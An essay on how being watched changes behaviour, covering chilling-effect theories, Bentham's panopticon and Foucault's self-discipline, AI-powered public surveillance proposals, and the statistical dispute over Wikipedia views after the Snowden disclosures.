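# How Being Watched Changes Behaviour: Self-Discipline, Chilling Effects and the Prospect of a Superintelligent Watcher

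## Chilling effects and how they are measured

In 2018 the police of Chula Vista, a Californian city near the Mexican border, began sending drones to emergency calls. The drones have since flown about 20,000 times, and some residents say they are afraid to use their own backyards because a camera may be passing overhead. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney describes this in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to the book *Chilling Effects*. The residents' fear affects a legal activity that the city did not buy the drones to stop.

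Lawyers and social scientists use the term "chilling effect" when people refrain from lawful activity because they fear what may happen if, for instance, someone observes it. Deterrence means that people refrain from the acts a rule is meant to stop. A speed camera that slows down speeding drivers deters them, but it has a chilling effect if it leads a careful driver to stay away from a political meeting because it would record her number plate on the way. Self-censorship is a narrower term for withholding or softening speech, questions or searches without being ordered to.

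How much observation changes behaviour depends heavily on salience, which is how aware people are of being observed when they act. A station camera may record as much in its tenth year as in its first week, but by then few passengers think about it. If their behaviour drifts back to what it was before, psychologists call this habituation. Salience matters more as watching becomes less visible. *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* (Büchi, Festic and Latzer, 2022) uses the word dataveillance for the automated, continuous collection, storage and analysis of people's digital traces, a process they cannot feel as it happens.

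### Why people drop lawful things

The idea of a chilling effect developed in American free speech law. Paul Freund used the term in a 1951 law review article, and the Supreme Court later invoked it against overreaching anti-communist statutes. Its best-known statement comes from the 1964 libel case *New York Times v. Sullivan*. Justice William Brennan reasoned that if critics of officials must guarantee every factual claim or face unlimited damages, they will keep quiet even about things that are true, because they doubt they can prove them in court or fear the expense of trying.

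Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, turned this reasoning into a theory, which Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, explains at length and then attacks. The theory starts from the fact that courts make mistakes. Someone who knows that her act is lawful still risks a court finding otherwise, and she may have to pay to defend herself even if she wins. Suppose publishing an accurate story about a local builder is worth $500 to a blogger, but she sees a 2 percent chance of a lawsuit that would cost her $50,000. The expected cost is $1,000, so she drops the story, even though she knows that publishing it would be lawful. On this account, chill should grow with the vagueness of the law, the size of the penalty and the price of a lawyer, and legislators can lessen it by reducing any of the three.

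Penney objects that people rarely know the law and seldom calculate like this, and cites a review of studies that found the effects of deterrence "modest to negligible". Most of that evidence concerns crime, though, and a newspaper with lawyers on its staff may well calculate this way. Schauer's theory has more trouble explaining changes in conduct that no law restricts. After Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013, views of Wikipedia articles about terrorism fell, even though nobody faced arrest for reading them. Penney concludes that fear of punishment cannot explain the fall. But Penney also grants in the same article that a monitored person might fear a wrongful accusation, and that fear fits Schauer's theory well enough. The Wikipedia case therefore seems to be weaker evidence against Schauer than Penney suggests.

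Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar who wrote as governments were building up their databases after September 2001, widened the list of things people may fear from surveillance. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* and later articles, Solove (2005) considered what may happen to a record outside the courtroom. It may leak and embarrass someone, a thief may use it, an official may put the person on a watch list, or a later owner of the data may use it for a purpose nobody mentioned at the start. Solove also likened widespread surveillance to pollution because it harms the general atmosphere as well as individuals. He did not think all looking was harmful. In a passage in the Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, he notes that bus passengers expect others to look at them, but persistent gawking makes them anxious.

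If Solove is right, chilling effects depend more on what records are kept about people than on what the rules forbid. Companies should therefore cause them as well as states, and deleting the records should weaken the effect. Solove's theory still assumes that people weigh risks, however, and Penney thinks this assumption is wrong.

Penney himself attributes chilling effects to conformity. People who suspect that someone is watching, or who cannot tell what the law allows, are unsure how to act, so they do what they think others would do. In the classic demonstration, from the 1930s, Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room and asked them how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary, but a still light seems to move in the dark. Alone, people gave widely different answers. In groups of three, answering aloud, they converged on a shared figure, and they kept to it when later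 tested alone. Penney also cites an experiment by Yuval Feldman and Alon Harel in which people relied more on social norms the more ambiguous the law was.

*We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* lists four factors that should strengthen a chilling effect: observation, uncertainty, how personal the threat is, and the power of whoever is behind it. The factors add up, so a person who faces several should hold back more than a person who faces one. A threat that names one person should have a strong effect, and a vague statute addressed to everybody only a weak one. The theory also allows that people under pressure may become more abusive where abuse is the group's norm, which neither Schauer nor Solove would lead one to expect.

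If silence and shouting both count as conformity, the theory can't predict behaviour unless someone has established the norm beforehand. Sherif's participants also had no way of knowing the right answer and little reason to care about it, so their situation differs from that of a citizen who knows exactly what she wants to read.

An example can help tell the three apart. A student wants to read about dirty bombs for an essay and suspects that someone will log her visit to the page.

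- Parliament passes a law that nobody may suffer prosecution for reading. On Schauer's account she should now go ahead. On Solove's she still has the watch list to think about.
- The site deletes its logs every night. Most of Solove's worry goes with them, but on Penney's account she may hesitate as long as someone can see her at the moment of reading.
- She learns that most of her classmates read the page last week. Schauer and Solove give her little reason to act differently. Penney gives her a strong one.

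Real events usually change several of these things at once, and more than one of the theories may apply to the same person.

### What a chilled person does instead

The obvious response to being watched is to stop the watched activity. In *Chilling Effects* (2026), Penney and the security researcher Bruce Schneier give the example of American students who no longer protest on campus under the second Trump administration. They attribute this to fear, but mention that others blame apathy, among other things. The absence of protests is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

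Other people carry on but soften what they do. The same essay describes researchers who remove words that might attract federal scrutiny from their grant applications, and professors who rewrite their syllabuses. Norton (2025), in *Fear and Free Speech*, observes that speakers who fear punishment often express themselves less, or differently. Some people may switch channels, asking a friend what they would otherwise have typed into a search engine. Others may do more of what the watcher seems to approve of, such as posting a patriotic message they would not have written last year. Penney calls chilling effects "productive" because they generate compliant speech as well as silence.

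Only stopping shows up as a simple drop in a count. A softened grant application still counts as one application, and the patriotic message raises the total. When a person moves elsewhere, the count falls in one place and rises in another, so a researcher who counts visits to a single website will overstate what people have given up.

Some legal scholars doubt that surveillance has much of a chilling effect. Eric Posner argued in 2013 that the evidence suggested Americans had become more politically active over twelve years of growing surveillance. David Sklansky noted that people share their lives freely online, and that employees keep emailing although their employers monitor them. Penney replies that people keep speaking, but their speech becomes less robust and less experimental. He is right that the amount of speech cannot settle the matter. But he needs a way to measure how robust or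 experimental speech is, because without one, no amount of lively argument could count as evidence against his claim.

### Evidence of things that did not happen

A server log records the pages people opened, but not the pages they considered and decided not to open. To measure a chilling effect, researchers therefore have to estimate what people would have done if they had not felt watched. There are three main ways to do this.

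Researchers can measure chilling effects by asking people whether they have changed their behaviour. In 2018 the press revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested data from the Facebook profiles of more than 87 million people. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* reports a survey of over 2,200 American social media users conducted a few months later. Of these, 42 percent said that the scandal had changed what they did on Facebook: 25 percent censored their posts, 19 percent posted less, 19 percent changed their privacy settings, and 10 percent deleted or deactivated their accounts. A survey like this can distinguish people who tone down their posts from people who leave, which a count of posts cannot do. But the answers are self-reported, and nobody checked them against the posts.

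When people say in a survey that they worry about privacy, that is poor evidence that they have changed their conduct. The economist Alessandro Acquisti and others have described a "privacy paradox", in which people who say they care about privacy will not pay for it, or trade it away for small rewards. Critics of the paradox argue that badly designed surveys exaggerate the concern, and Acquisti himself has found that people who start out with more privacy do act to keep it. People who trade away some privacy may also still change their behaviour when observed. A shopper may hand over his address for a discount and still avoid searching for the symptoms of a disease. Surveys can also understate the effect of observation, if Penney is right that people sometimes conform without noticing.

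Randomised experiments test whether reminders of surveillance cause people to respond differently. The researcher randomly assigns some participants to see a reminder and compares them with those who do not. Because random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance differences, a difference in their responses can be attributed to the reminder. However, these experiments tend to be less realistic than studies of everyday behaviour. The sessions are short, little is at stake, and the outcome is often what people say they intend to do. Participants also know they are in a study, so even those who see no reminder are observed to some extent. And the experiments vary how much participants think about surveillance more than how much they are watched.

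In a natural experiment, researchers use an outside event, such as a scandal or a change in the law, to compare behaviour before and after it, or between people it affected and people it did not. They can study real behaviour, possibly in millions of cases, among people who did not know at the time that they were part of a study. But anything else that happened in the same weeks could also explain the differences they find.

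A scandal also changes what people know, though the amount of watching may stay the same. Büchi and colleagues build their theory on such moments, which they call salience shocks. A data scandal makes people more aware that someone is collecting their digital traces. They then think a bad outcome is more likely, like the activity less, and have a weaker intention to do it. Each shock may slightly lower the baseline of free communication in a society. This last step is a hypothesis, and testing it requires long-term data.

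### Reading an interrupted time series

Researchers usually study such data with interrupted time series analysis. They fit one trend to the period before an event and another to the period after it, then test for a sudden jump at the event and for a change in slope.

Suppose a town library makes 1,000 loans of books about illegal drugs in month 1, and the number rises by 10 a month, reaching 1,110 in month 12. Then the local paper reports that the police have been reading the borrowing records. Loans fall to 1,000 in month 13, then rise by 10 a month again, reaching 1,110 in month 24.

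Compare the average of the first year with the average of the second and nothing has happened: both are 1,055. But the old trend was heading for 1,120 loans in month 13. Against that line the library is 120 loans short, and it stays 120 short every month for the rest of the year. In general form the model is

loans = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − 13)·D

where t is the month and D is 0 before the report and 1 from month 13 on. The number b is the old slope, c is the jump and d is the change of slope. Here b is 10, c is −120 and d is 0. Had loans risen by 20 a month after the report, d would be 10 and the gap would close within a year, which is what habituation would look like. Had they stayed flat at 1,000, d would be −10, and by month 24 the gap would have grown to 230.

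All of this assumes that the old trend would have continued. But interest in the subject may have been about to level off anyway, or the library may have cut its opening hours in month 13. A comparison series helps with the second problem. If loans of gardening books also fell that month, the police are probably not the reason. The comparison does not help with borrowers who now read the same books in the library instead of taking them home. The model counts them as if they had stopped reading the books.

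We also can't tell from the figure of 120 who the missing borrowers were. The town may be glad if the report put off a man who planned to make methamphetamine, but nobody gained if it put off a mother who wanted to know what to look for in her son, and the two loans look identical in the data. A library's customers can at least buy the book somewhere else. They would have no such alternative under a watcher that nobody could get away from, such as the superintelligent AI that some writers have proposed as a guard against catastrophe. In either case, we need to know whether observation stops only harmful acts or also attempts that people would be better off making.

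## Bentham's panopticon and Foucault's theory of self-discipline

In 1787 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described a building whose occupants could never escape a watcher. He was staying in White Russia, now Belarus, where his brother was about to build a round "inspection house". An advertisement in an English newspaper about a house of correction made him think the same plan would suit prisoners, and he explained it in a series of letters, reprinted as *Panopticon* (Bentham, 1995). Nearly two centuries later the French philosopher Michel Foucault based a theory of how observation changes people on Bentham's design, and writers on surveillance have used or disputed that theory ever since.

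### A ring of cells and a lodge

In Bentham's panopticon, the cells line the outer wall and the inspector's lodge stands in the middle, with an empty ring of floor around it. Each cell has a window on the outside and an iron grating on the inside, so daylight passes through and the inspector can see everything the prisoner does. The walls between the cells extend a few feet past the gratings to stop prisoners from seeing one another. At night, lamps with reflectors light the cells from the lodge. Bentham's example was 100 feet across, with 48 cells on each floor. Two floors would hold 96 prisoners and six would hold 288.

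Hiding the inspector from the prisoners took more ingenuity. Blinds cover the lodge windows, but light shining right through would still have shown whether anyone was inside, so Bentham divided the lodge into quarters with thin partitions. A tin tube runs from each cell to the lodge so that the inspector can speak to one prisoner without the others knowing he is busy.

Bentham wrote that, ideally, someone would watch every prisoner at every moment. Since that was impossible, the next best thing was for each prisoner to have reason to think someone was watching and no way to check. Bentham called this the inspector's "apparent omnipresence".

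But Bentham did not think the appearance of being watched was enough. He expected prisoners to test the inspector with a slight offence, then try a bigger one if nothing happened, until they had learned how strict the inspection really was. Suppose the inspector watches each cell a tenth of the time, at unpredictable moments, and punishes every offence he sees. A prisoner who commits ten small offences has a 35 percent chance of getting away with all of them (0.9^10). If the inspector watched half the time, that chance would be about one in a thousand. So a prisoner who has got away with ten offences can be fairly sure that the inspector watches him less than half the time, even though the blinds hide the inspector from view.

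Bentham preferred a circular building partly because an inspector at its centre could see half the cells without moving, while one who had to visit 96 cells in turn could give each only about one percent of his day. Bentham also wanted the inspector's family to live in the lodge, the larger the better, because people with little else to look at would watch the cells without pay. The prison could work almost as well when the inspector was absent, but only if he was seldom absent for long.

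### What Bentham expected of it

Bentham expected the design to make escape from prisons nearly impossible. Prisoners who had never seen one another couldn't plot together, and nobody could spend hours working on an iron bar unobserved. Keepers wouldn't need chains. He thought prisoners would benefit too, because the head keeper could see how his staff treated them. His answer to the old question of who guards the guards was to open the prison to inspection. Magistrates could inspect the whole place from the lodge in minutes, and he wanted the doors open to any curious member of the public.

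Bentham expected inspection to be less useful in workshops. He thought its use was obvious where an employer paid by the day, but a man on piece rates already had a reason to work hard, so there was little point in watching him except to teach him or prevent waste. Bentham therefore saw inspection partly as a substitute for a worker's own stake in the result.

In schools, Bentham wrote, the panopticon would end play, chatter and cheating during lessons, and teachers would no longer mistake a slow child for a lazy one. He was less sure about watching children all day and night. Others might object, he wrote, that children learn from quarrelling among themselves, that constant pressure might stunt their minds, and that the result might be "a set of machines under the similitude of men". He answered that the test was whether the children would be happy: "call them machines: so they were but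 happy ones, I should not care". That answer works only for someone who agrees that happiness is all that matters. The letter is partly a joke, as Bentham admitted in the preface, but he raised in it the main worry about chilling effects long before they had a name.

Bentham also distinguished his plan from secret listening. Dionysius, a tyrant of ancient Syracuse, supposedly had a device for detecting offences by overhearing prisoners who suspected nothing. Bentham wanted to prevent offences, so his prisoners had to be certain that their keeper knew everything they did. He added that the inspector would concern himself only with outward acts and leave people's thoughts to God, but Foucault disagreed.

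### Foucault's argument, step by step

*Discipline and Punish*, Foucault's history of the prison, came out in French in 1975. The argument is mostly in two chapters, *The means of correct training* (Foucault, 1977) and *Panopticism* (Foucault, 1995).

Foucault's account of discipline begins with a change in who was visible. Kings used to display their power in processions and ceremonies, while most of their subjects lived and died without anyone recording what they did. Foucault argues that schools, barracks and hospitals reversed this during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The people in charge became harder to see, and pupils, soldiers and patients came under constant observation. The panopticon keeps the prisoner in full light, which gives him less protection than the darkness of a dungeon.

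The prisoner must also always see the tower but never know whether anyone is looking out of it. Foucault compares this with the rules for a town struck by plague at the end of the seventeenth century. An official locked people into their houses and called each of them to a window every day, and anyone who left risked execution. This emergency measure took many guards. Bentham's tower would need far fewer, so it could be used every day. Its surveillance would be "permanent in its effects, even if it is discontinuous in its action".

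The watched person also needs a standard to measure up to, which Foucault calls a norm. A law divides acts into permitted and forbidden ones, whereas an institution uses a norm to compare people with one another, so they can fall short of it without doing anything illegal. The École Militaire, a military school in Paris, sorted its pupils into classes by their conduct and gave each class its own epaulettes, from silver for the "very good" to brown wool for the "bad". For a time it also had a "shameful" class, whose members wore sackcloth. Pupils could move up or down as new reports came in. Frequent examinations kept the comparison up to date, and one French engineering school held sixteen a year. The marks went into files, which turned each pupil or patient into what Foucault calls a case.

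Finally, because someone may be watching, the prisoner checks his own conduct before anyone else can. He plays both the watcher's part and his own, and so "becomes the principle of his own subjection", which is what Foucault means by self-discipline. Once it has taken hold, the people in charge need less force, and in the ideal case they need not watch at all. According to Foucault, it makes no difference who sits in the tower or why. Bentham, by contrast, insisted on real inspection and warned that anyone who set up a school of this kind should be very sure of the schoolmaster.

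### Restrained or formed

Foucault argues that discipline does more than deter people; he writes that it "makes" individuals. A shoplifter who notices a guard and walks out has changed his plans, but he still wants the goods. A pupil with bad handwriting, however, has to copy out more lines, so the punishment is also practice. After some years his handwriting is neat, and he has probably come to think of himself as a diligent boy or a hopeless one. Soldiers and factory workers also became faster and more skilled under observation. Foucault thought it was a mistake to describe power only as something that represses and censors, because it also produces abilities and the kinds of people who have them.

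If Foucault is right, the methods for measuring chilling effects will miss part of what observation does. An interrupted time series can detect readers who stop visiting a page in June, but not people who grew up under observation and never thought of visiting it, because they never behaved differently.

Adam Smith believed that people improve by imagining how an impartial spectator would judge them. Foucault's description of someone who checks his own conduct against a standard would fit Smith's conscientious man about as well as it fits the prisoner. The two must differ in where the standard comes from and whether they are free to reject it, and we can't determine either just from knowing that someone has internalised a standard.

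Foucault's evidence is also weaker than his conclusions. He quotes school manuals, army regulations, workshop rules and architects' plans, which show what the people in charge wanted but seldom what became of the pupils and soldiers. He cites a workshop code of 1809 that forbade workers to amuse their workmates with gestures, but the rule may even suggest that they were doing it.

### Conditions and predictions

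Foucault's argument implies four conditions for his theory to hold, though he did not list them. People must know that someone may be watching. They must be unable to tell when, or they could behave well only at those times. They must know the norm they are expected to meet. And falling short of it must at least occasionally bring a penalty, though a mild one is enough. In the French schools that Foucault studied, a teacher's coldness counted as punishment.

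Suppose a school installs a one-way mirror in its reading room and tells the pupils that a teacher may be behind it. Foucault's theory makes three predictions about the pupils.

The pupils should be just as quiet on days when nobody is behind the mirror. That result would show that believing they might be watched matters more than actually being watched, but it would not favour Foucault over a theory of deterrence. Pupils who merely fear punishment will also keep quiet as long as they think a teacher might be there.

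Foucault's theory also predicts that watched pupils will give up things that the rules allow. A girl who likes to stare out of the window while she thinks may stop, because that isn't what a good pupil looks like. Simple deterrence does not predict this, but other theories do. On Schauer's account, she might fear that the teacher will mistake thinking for idling, and Penney would expect her to copy the girls around her.

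The theory's most telling prediction is about what happens after the watching stops. Suppose the school bricks up the mirror and announces that nobody will watch the room any more. Pupils who only feared punishment should soon start whispering again, while those who have learned to supervise themselves should keep reading. How long they kept reading would matter, because some pupils won't believe the announcement at first, and a habit can last for weeks without any change in character. Researchers can run much the same test on adults when workplaces switch off their monitoring.

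Habituation complicates this, because after a term the pupils may hardly notice the mirror. Foucault would expect them to stay quiet even once they have forgotten about it, so it counts against his theory if they go back to whispering while it is still there. A study therefore has to measure what people do as well as how often they think about the watcher.

### A prison that nobody built

Bentham's prison was never built. Neil Davie's *The Panopticon* describes him waiting in London in March 1811 for the government to decide, after a series of promises dating back to the early 1790s. A site had already been bought. Someone else designed the national prison that opened there, at Millbank, in 1816, and according to Wikipedia's *Panopticon* it owed little to Bentham beyond some offices and a chapel in the middle.

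Foucault based a theory of modern society on a building that did not exist. He anticipated the objection to this, describing the panopticon as "the diagram of a mechanism of power reduced to its ideal form", with all resistance and friction left out. That is a fair way to build a model. Physicists also ignore friction when they calculate how a ball rolls down a slope, but they then measure how far real balls depart from the calculation. Foucault made no such comparison for the panopticon, even though his claim that "a real subjection is born mechanically from a fictitious relation" is about what happens to people.

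Foucault's own material includes a good deal of resistance to supervision. He quotes an entry in the *Encyclopédie*, the eighteenth-century French reference work, about large factories where clerks supervised the workers harshly. The workers either cost more or left soon after they arrived. Those who left had evidently understood what the clerks wanted and chosen to go elsewhere. A prisoner can't do that, and Bentham's prisoner is also alone, locked in and forced to work, so if he behaves well, it is hard to know how much of it is due to the tower. The theory should hold better where people can't leave, but there it is also hardest to separate the effect of observation from that of confinement.

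### Data that nobody notices

A different objection is that surveillance no longer works like the panopticon's tower. In a short text published in English in 1992, the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze suggested that people now live in "societies of control", where PINs, barcodes and similar devices help determine which opportunities are open to them. A bank can refuse a customer a loan because of her spending even if she never felt watched, so it can have power over her without changing her behaviour.

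In *The surveillant assemblage*, the sociologists Haggerty and Ericson (2000) developed this idea by describing many separate systems that are growing together, with no single inspector in charge. Each system turns a person into a stream of data, such as purchases or journeys. Combining the streams can produce a "data double", a profile that officials or companies then act on. Abbey and Akbari (2025), in *A Critique of Surveillant Assemblage*, say the article greatly influenced the study of surveillance, but they think it needs ideas from feminist and other theories.

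Manokha (2018), in *Surveillance, panopticism, and self-discipline in the digital age*, defends the panopticon as a model of surveillance. He thinks its critics have concentrated on the power watchers hold over other people and neglected Foucault's later work on what people do to themselves. Internet users restrain and censor themselves without being forced to. Manokha relies on studies of chilling effects after the Snowden disclosures, and concludes that "panoptic" suits the digital world even better than it suited the nineteenth century.

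Both sides may be right about different things. Bentham had already excluded the secret collection of information when he distinguished his inspector from Dionysius, and Foucault's prisoner has to know that he is visible. People can lose a loan or a job because of a profile they don't know about, but it can't make them discipline themselves. That may change when a scandal brings the profile to their attention, which Büchi and colleagues call a salience shock. Measurements are needed to establish how long the effect then lasts and whether Manokha's comparison with the nineteenth century holds.

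I would be more cautious than Manokha about what the studies after Snowden can prove.

Someone who avoids a search because an official might misread it has restrained himself, but his character and curiosity may not have changed. Solove's theory, in which people worry about what may happen to their records, explains his restraint just as well. To show self-discipline in Foucault's sense, researchers would have to find that people had come to share the norm, or that they kept following it once they knew nobody was collecting anything.

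### Could any result count against it?

Foucault's theory, like Penney's theory of conformity, is easy to state in a form that no evidence could refute. A defender could attribute conformity to discipline, take rebellion as a sign of how strong the pressure was, and explain unchanged behaviour by saying that people internalised the norm long ago.

The remedy is again to specify the norm and the conditions in advance. The theory fails in a given case if people know they may be watched, can't tell when, understand what the watcher expects and face some consequence, but still behave as they did before. It also fails, at least as an account of how people are formed, if the change disappears as soon as they learn that the watching has stopped. Foucault made one claim bold enough to test, that the panopticon produces "homogeneous effects of power" whatever its use. Bentham's remarks on piece rates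 suggest otherwise, since he expected inspection to do much less for workers who had their own reasons to work.

### People who want the effect

Some powerful people openly want observation to improve behaviour. In September 2024 Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, told financial analysts that "citizens will be on their best behavior" because cameras would constantly record and report what they did (Fortune, 2024). Ellison expected AI to review the footage from cars, front doors and police officers. The police would also be supervised, and AI would report any problem to the appropriate person (Fortune, 2025).

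In December 2025 Shabana Mahmood, then Britain's Home Secretary, told the former prime minister Tony Blair about the "ultimate vision" she had held in her previous post as justice secretary. The Spectator quotes her as saying that she wanted to use AI and technology to achieve what Bentham had attempted, so that "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times". UnHerd (2026) took this to include the general public, and Scottish Legal News also thought she appeared to suggest this. But she was speaking only of one part of the criminal justice system.

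Bentham relied on prisoners' uncertainty about whether they were being watched, because no inspector could watch every cell at once. AI software that analyses every camera feed comes much closer to the constant inspection he considered ideal but impossible. If people tested it with small offences, the software would be watching, though nobody might act on its reports.

Ellison's phrase also covers more than obeying the law. A dinner guest on her best behaviour avoids awkward subjects and keeps her stranger opinions to herself. If constant recording did put citizens on their best behaviour, they would probably stop doing some lawful things too.

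## Wikipedia reading after the Snowden disclosures, and the dispute in court

On 6 June 2013 the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* published the first stories from secret documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The stories described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained people's data from American internet companies. The documents also revealed Upstream, in which the agency tapped the cables and routers that carry internet traffic through the United States and searched that traffic for terms of interest. In a 2014 Pew survey, 87 percent of American adults said they had heard something about the government collecting information on calls, emails and other online communications, and about half of those had heard "a lot".

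The NSA had been watching for years before most people found out, so a change in reading habits in June 2013 would probably be a response to the news. Penney used the disclosures as a natural experiment in his 2016 article about Wikipedia, *Chilling Effects*. He and Schneier later wrote an essay with the same title.

### Forty-eight articles over 32 months

Penney needed topics that might make a reader nervous. To avoid picking ones that suited his theory, he took a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and matched 48 from its "terrorism" category to English Wikipedia articles. The keywords include obvious ones, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and less alarming ones, such as "Pakistan", "Nigeria" and "recruitment". Penney did not assume that readers knew about the list.

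He added up the views of all 48 articles for each month from January 2012 to August 2014, for 32 monthly totals and about 81 million views. Each view is one page load, so one person could account for many. The figures cover readers in every country, but only those on desktop computers, because the service that supplied the data left out phones.

To check that the topics were sensitive, Penney recruited 415 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They rated each topic from 1 to 5 on four questions:

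- how likely they would be to get into trouble if the government found out they had read about it
- how privacy-sensitive the topic was
- how likely they would be to delete their browser history afterwards
- how likely they would be to avoid the topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online

The question about avoidance had the highest average, 2.62, which Penney thought noteworthy. But the scale's midpoint is 3, so on average the raters leaned towards saying they would read the articles anyway.

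Penney could not find a true control group, because online surveillance might affect anybody. He instead used three sets of articles whose readership he expected the disclosures not to affect. Two came from other parts of the same government list: 25 articles on domestic security, mostly about agencies, and 34 on infrastructure, such as "bridge" and "port authority". The third was 26 of the most popular articles of 2012 to 2014, including those on Google and the television series *Breaking Bad*.

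He then fitted an interrupted time series of the same form as in the library example:

views = β0 + β1·time + β2·intervention + β3·postslope + error

Here β0 is the starting level, β1 is the monthly trend before the disclosures, β2 is the jump or drop in June 2013, and β3 is the change in the trend from then on, so the new monthly trend is β1 + β3. "Postslope" counts the months from June 2013 on, and the error is the variation that the two lines don't explain.

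Penney chose June as the breakpoint in advance, so the regression can show that the line after June differs from the line before it, but not that the change happened in June.

### What happened to the views

Together, the 48 articles averaged 2,775,709 views a month before June 2013 and 2,249,095 from June on, a fall of 19 percent (Penney gives 19.5). Using the regression, he estimated an immediate drop of 995,085 views, about a third of the May total, and found no significant change in the monthly trend.

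Wikipedia's article on Hamas distorted this result. Fighting between Israel and Hamas in Gaza drew readers to it in November 2012 and again in July 2014. The article had 928,533 views in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, compared with an average of 71,912 in the other thirty months. The July 2014 spike, near the end of the series, tilts the second trend line upwards, so the line starts lower in June 2013 and the drop looks larger.

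When Penney left the Hamas article out, the drop shrank to 693,617 views, or 24 percent of the May total. The change in slope, a decrease of 67,513 views a month, became statistically significant. Views had been growing by 41,421 a month before June, and afterwards they fell by 26,092 a month. Penney took this as a sign that the chilling effect might be long-term or even permanent.

The estimated size of any lasting effect depends on how likely it is that the trend before the disclosures would have continued. If it had, the 47 articles would have had 3.6 million views in August 2014, more than Penney recorded for them in any month. The trend line for the months after the disclosures gives 1.9 million for that August. Much of the gap comes from assuming that interest in terrorism would have kept growing at the same pace for another fifteen months.

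The Hamas article drew more readers in July 2014, a year after the disclosures, than during the first war. Penney suggests that people may have wanted the news badly enough to read it despite their worries, or that the 2014 war may have brought in new readers who worried less. On either account, the fear of being watched was too weak to prevent more than a million views of an article about a group that the United States lists as terrorist.

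Overall traffic to English Wikipedia also fell in June 2013, by about 15 percent. Penney subtracted this from the drop of almost 25 percent, leaving about 10 percentage points that the overall decline did not explain. He noted that this was twice the 5 percent fall Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had found in Google searches for sensitive terms.

### A lawsuit that needed an injury

In March 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, and eight other organisations sued the NSA over Upstream. Their main obstacle was standing, the rule that people can sue only over a harm that the defendant has done them or is about to do them. Because surveillance is secret, its targets can rarely prove that they were subject to it.

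The Supreme Court had already made it hard to rely on a chilling effect instead. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people argued that the mere existence of the US Army's data collection on civilians chilled their speech. The Court held that a "subjective 'chill'" was no substitute for a specific, objective harm. It applied the same reasoning in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* in February 2013, four months before the Snowden stories. Five justices found the fear of NSA surveillance "too speculative" and regarded the costs of avoiding it as self-inflicted.

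Penney argued that his figures offered a way around these rulings. Page views can be counted even though a reader's fear is subjective, and Wikimedia loses readers whether or not it is itself afraid. Penney (2018), who took no fee, told the court in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* that awareness of NSA surveillance was "highly likely" to have had a large-scale chilling effect on Wikipedia's users.

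The Department of Justice hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to check the analysis. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he called Penney's model "deeply flawed, inappropriate, and likely biased". Both men filed again in March 2019. Their dispute shows unusually clearly how much an estimate of a chilling effect can depend on the analyst's choices.

### When the fall began

Salzberg argued that if the disclosures had caused the fall, each article should have gained readers until May 2013 and lost them from June. He found that monthly views peaked before May 2013 for 35 of the 48 articles, in May for two, and later for 11. He concluded that the events of June could not have caused the decline in views of those 35 articles.

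That conclusion doesn't follow. The month in which an article gets the most readers usually depends on the news, such as a kidnapping in Nigeria or a nuclear dispute with Iran. If every article had lost a quarter of its readers in June 2013 and its readership had otherwise varied at random, most articles would still have peaked at some point in the seventeen months before June, and only a few would have peaked in May. Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, made the related point that he had tested for a drop in June and had never assumed a peak in May.

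Salzberg's observation about the total is harder to dismiss. With the Hamas article excluded, total views peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and were already falling in May, before Snowden's disclosures. Such a spike raises the end of the first trend line and makes the later drop look larger.

Penney replied that the total fell by only 9 percent from April to May, but by 27 percent from May to July. The second period is twice as long, though the fall was still steeper per month.

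Salzberg also moved the break from June to May and still found a significant drop and a significant change of slope, so statistical significance alone cannot identify June as the turning point. But June fits better in his own output. For the 47 articles, the model explains 73 percent of the variation with a break in June, 67 percent with one in May and 60 percent with one in April.

Penney also compared the rival dates by cross-validation. He removed one month from the data, fitted the model to the rest, checked how well it predicted the missing month, and repeated this for every month. By his count, the June date gave better predictions than March, April and May in 46 of 48 tests.

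Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, pointed out that there were fewer distinct tests than that. Penney had counted total views and average views per article as separate tests, although they differ only in their units, like a height in feet and in inches. The sets of articles also overlapped heavily. Neighbouring months resemble each other, so leaving out one month at a time is a poor test for a time series.

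These objections weaken Penney's count but are not reasons to prefer April or May. More seriously, Penney compared June only with earlier months, so his tests could not have shown whether July or August fitted even better.

One of Salzberg's complaints is mistaken. He noted that only half of the monthly totals lay inside the 95 percent confidence band on Penney's graph, and thought about 95 percent should have. But such a band normally shows how uncertain the trend line is, not how widely individual months scatter around it.

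### The case of ammonium nitrate

Ammonium nitrate is a fertiliser that can also be used as an explosive. Penney's raters gave it a combined score of 2.61, which made it the fourth most sensitive of the 48 topics. In April 2013 its Wikipedia article had 138,363 views, nearly three times as many as in a normal month.

In 2016 Penney left the article out of his analysis of the most sensitive topics because that one month skewed the results. In his reply to Salzberg he included it as one of four articles whose views rose until June 2013 and then fell. He then redrew the graph with the April figure replaced by 49,316, the average of March and May, and found that the pattern remained.

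Salzberg objected that the guide to outliers that Penney cited allows such a replacement only when a figure is an error, and nobody had suggested that this one was. Replacing it also moved the article's peak to May, which fit a chilling effect better. Salzberg is right. Penney could have kept the true figure and given April 2013 its own term in the regression, which would have separated the spike from the trend without changing the data.

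Salzberg's explanation of the spike was less careful. In his first declaration he wrote that the Boston bombers had reportedly used ammonium nitrate, and in his second he acknowledged that they had not, though some news stories had discussed the possibility. A more obvious cause is the explosion at a fertiliser plant in the town of West, Texas, on 17 April 2013, two days after the bombing. The plant stored ammonium nitrate, and the explosion killed 15 people. Monthly totals cannot separate the effects of the two events, but the service Penney used also supplied daily counts, which would show whether readers came on the 15th or after the 17th.

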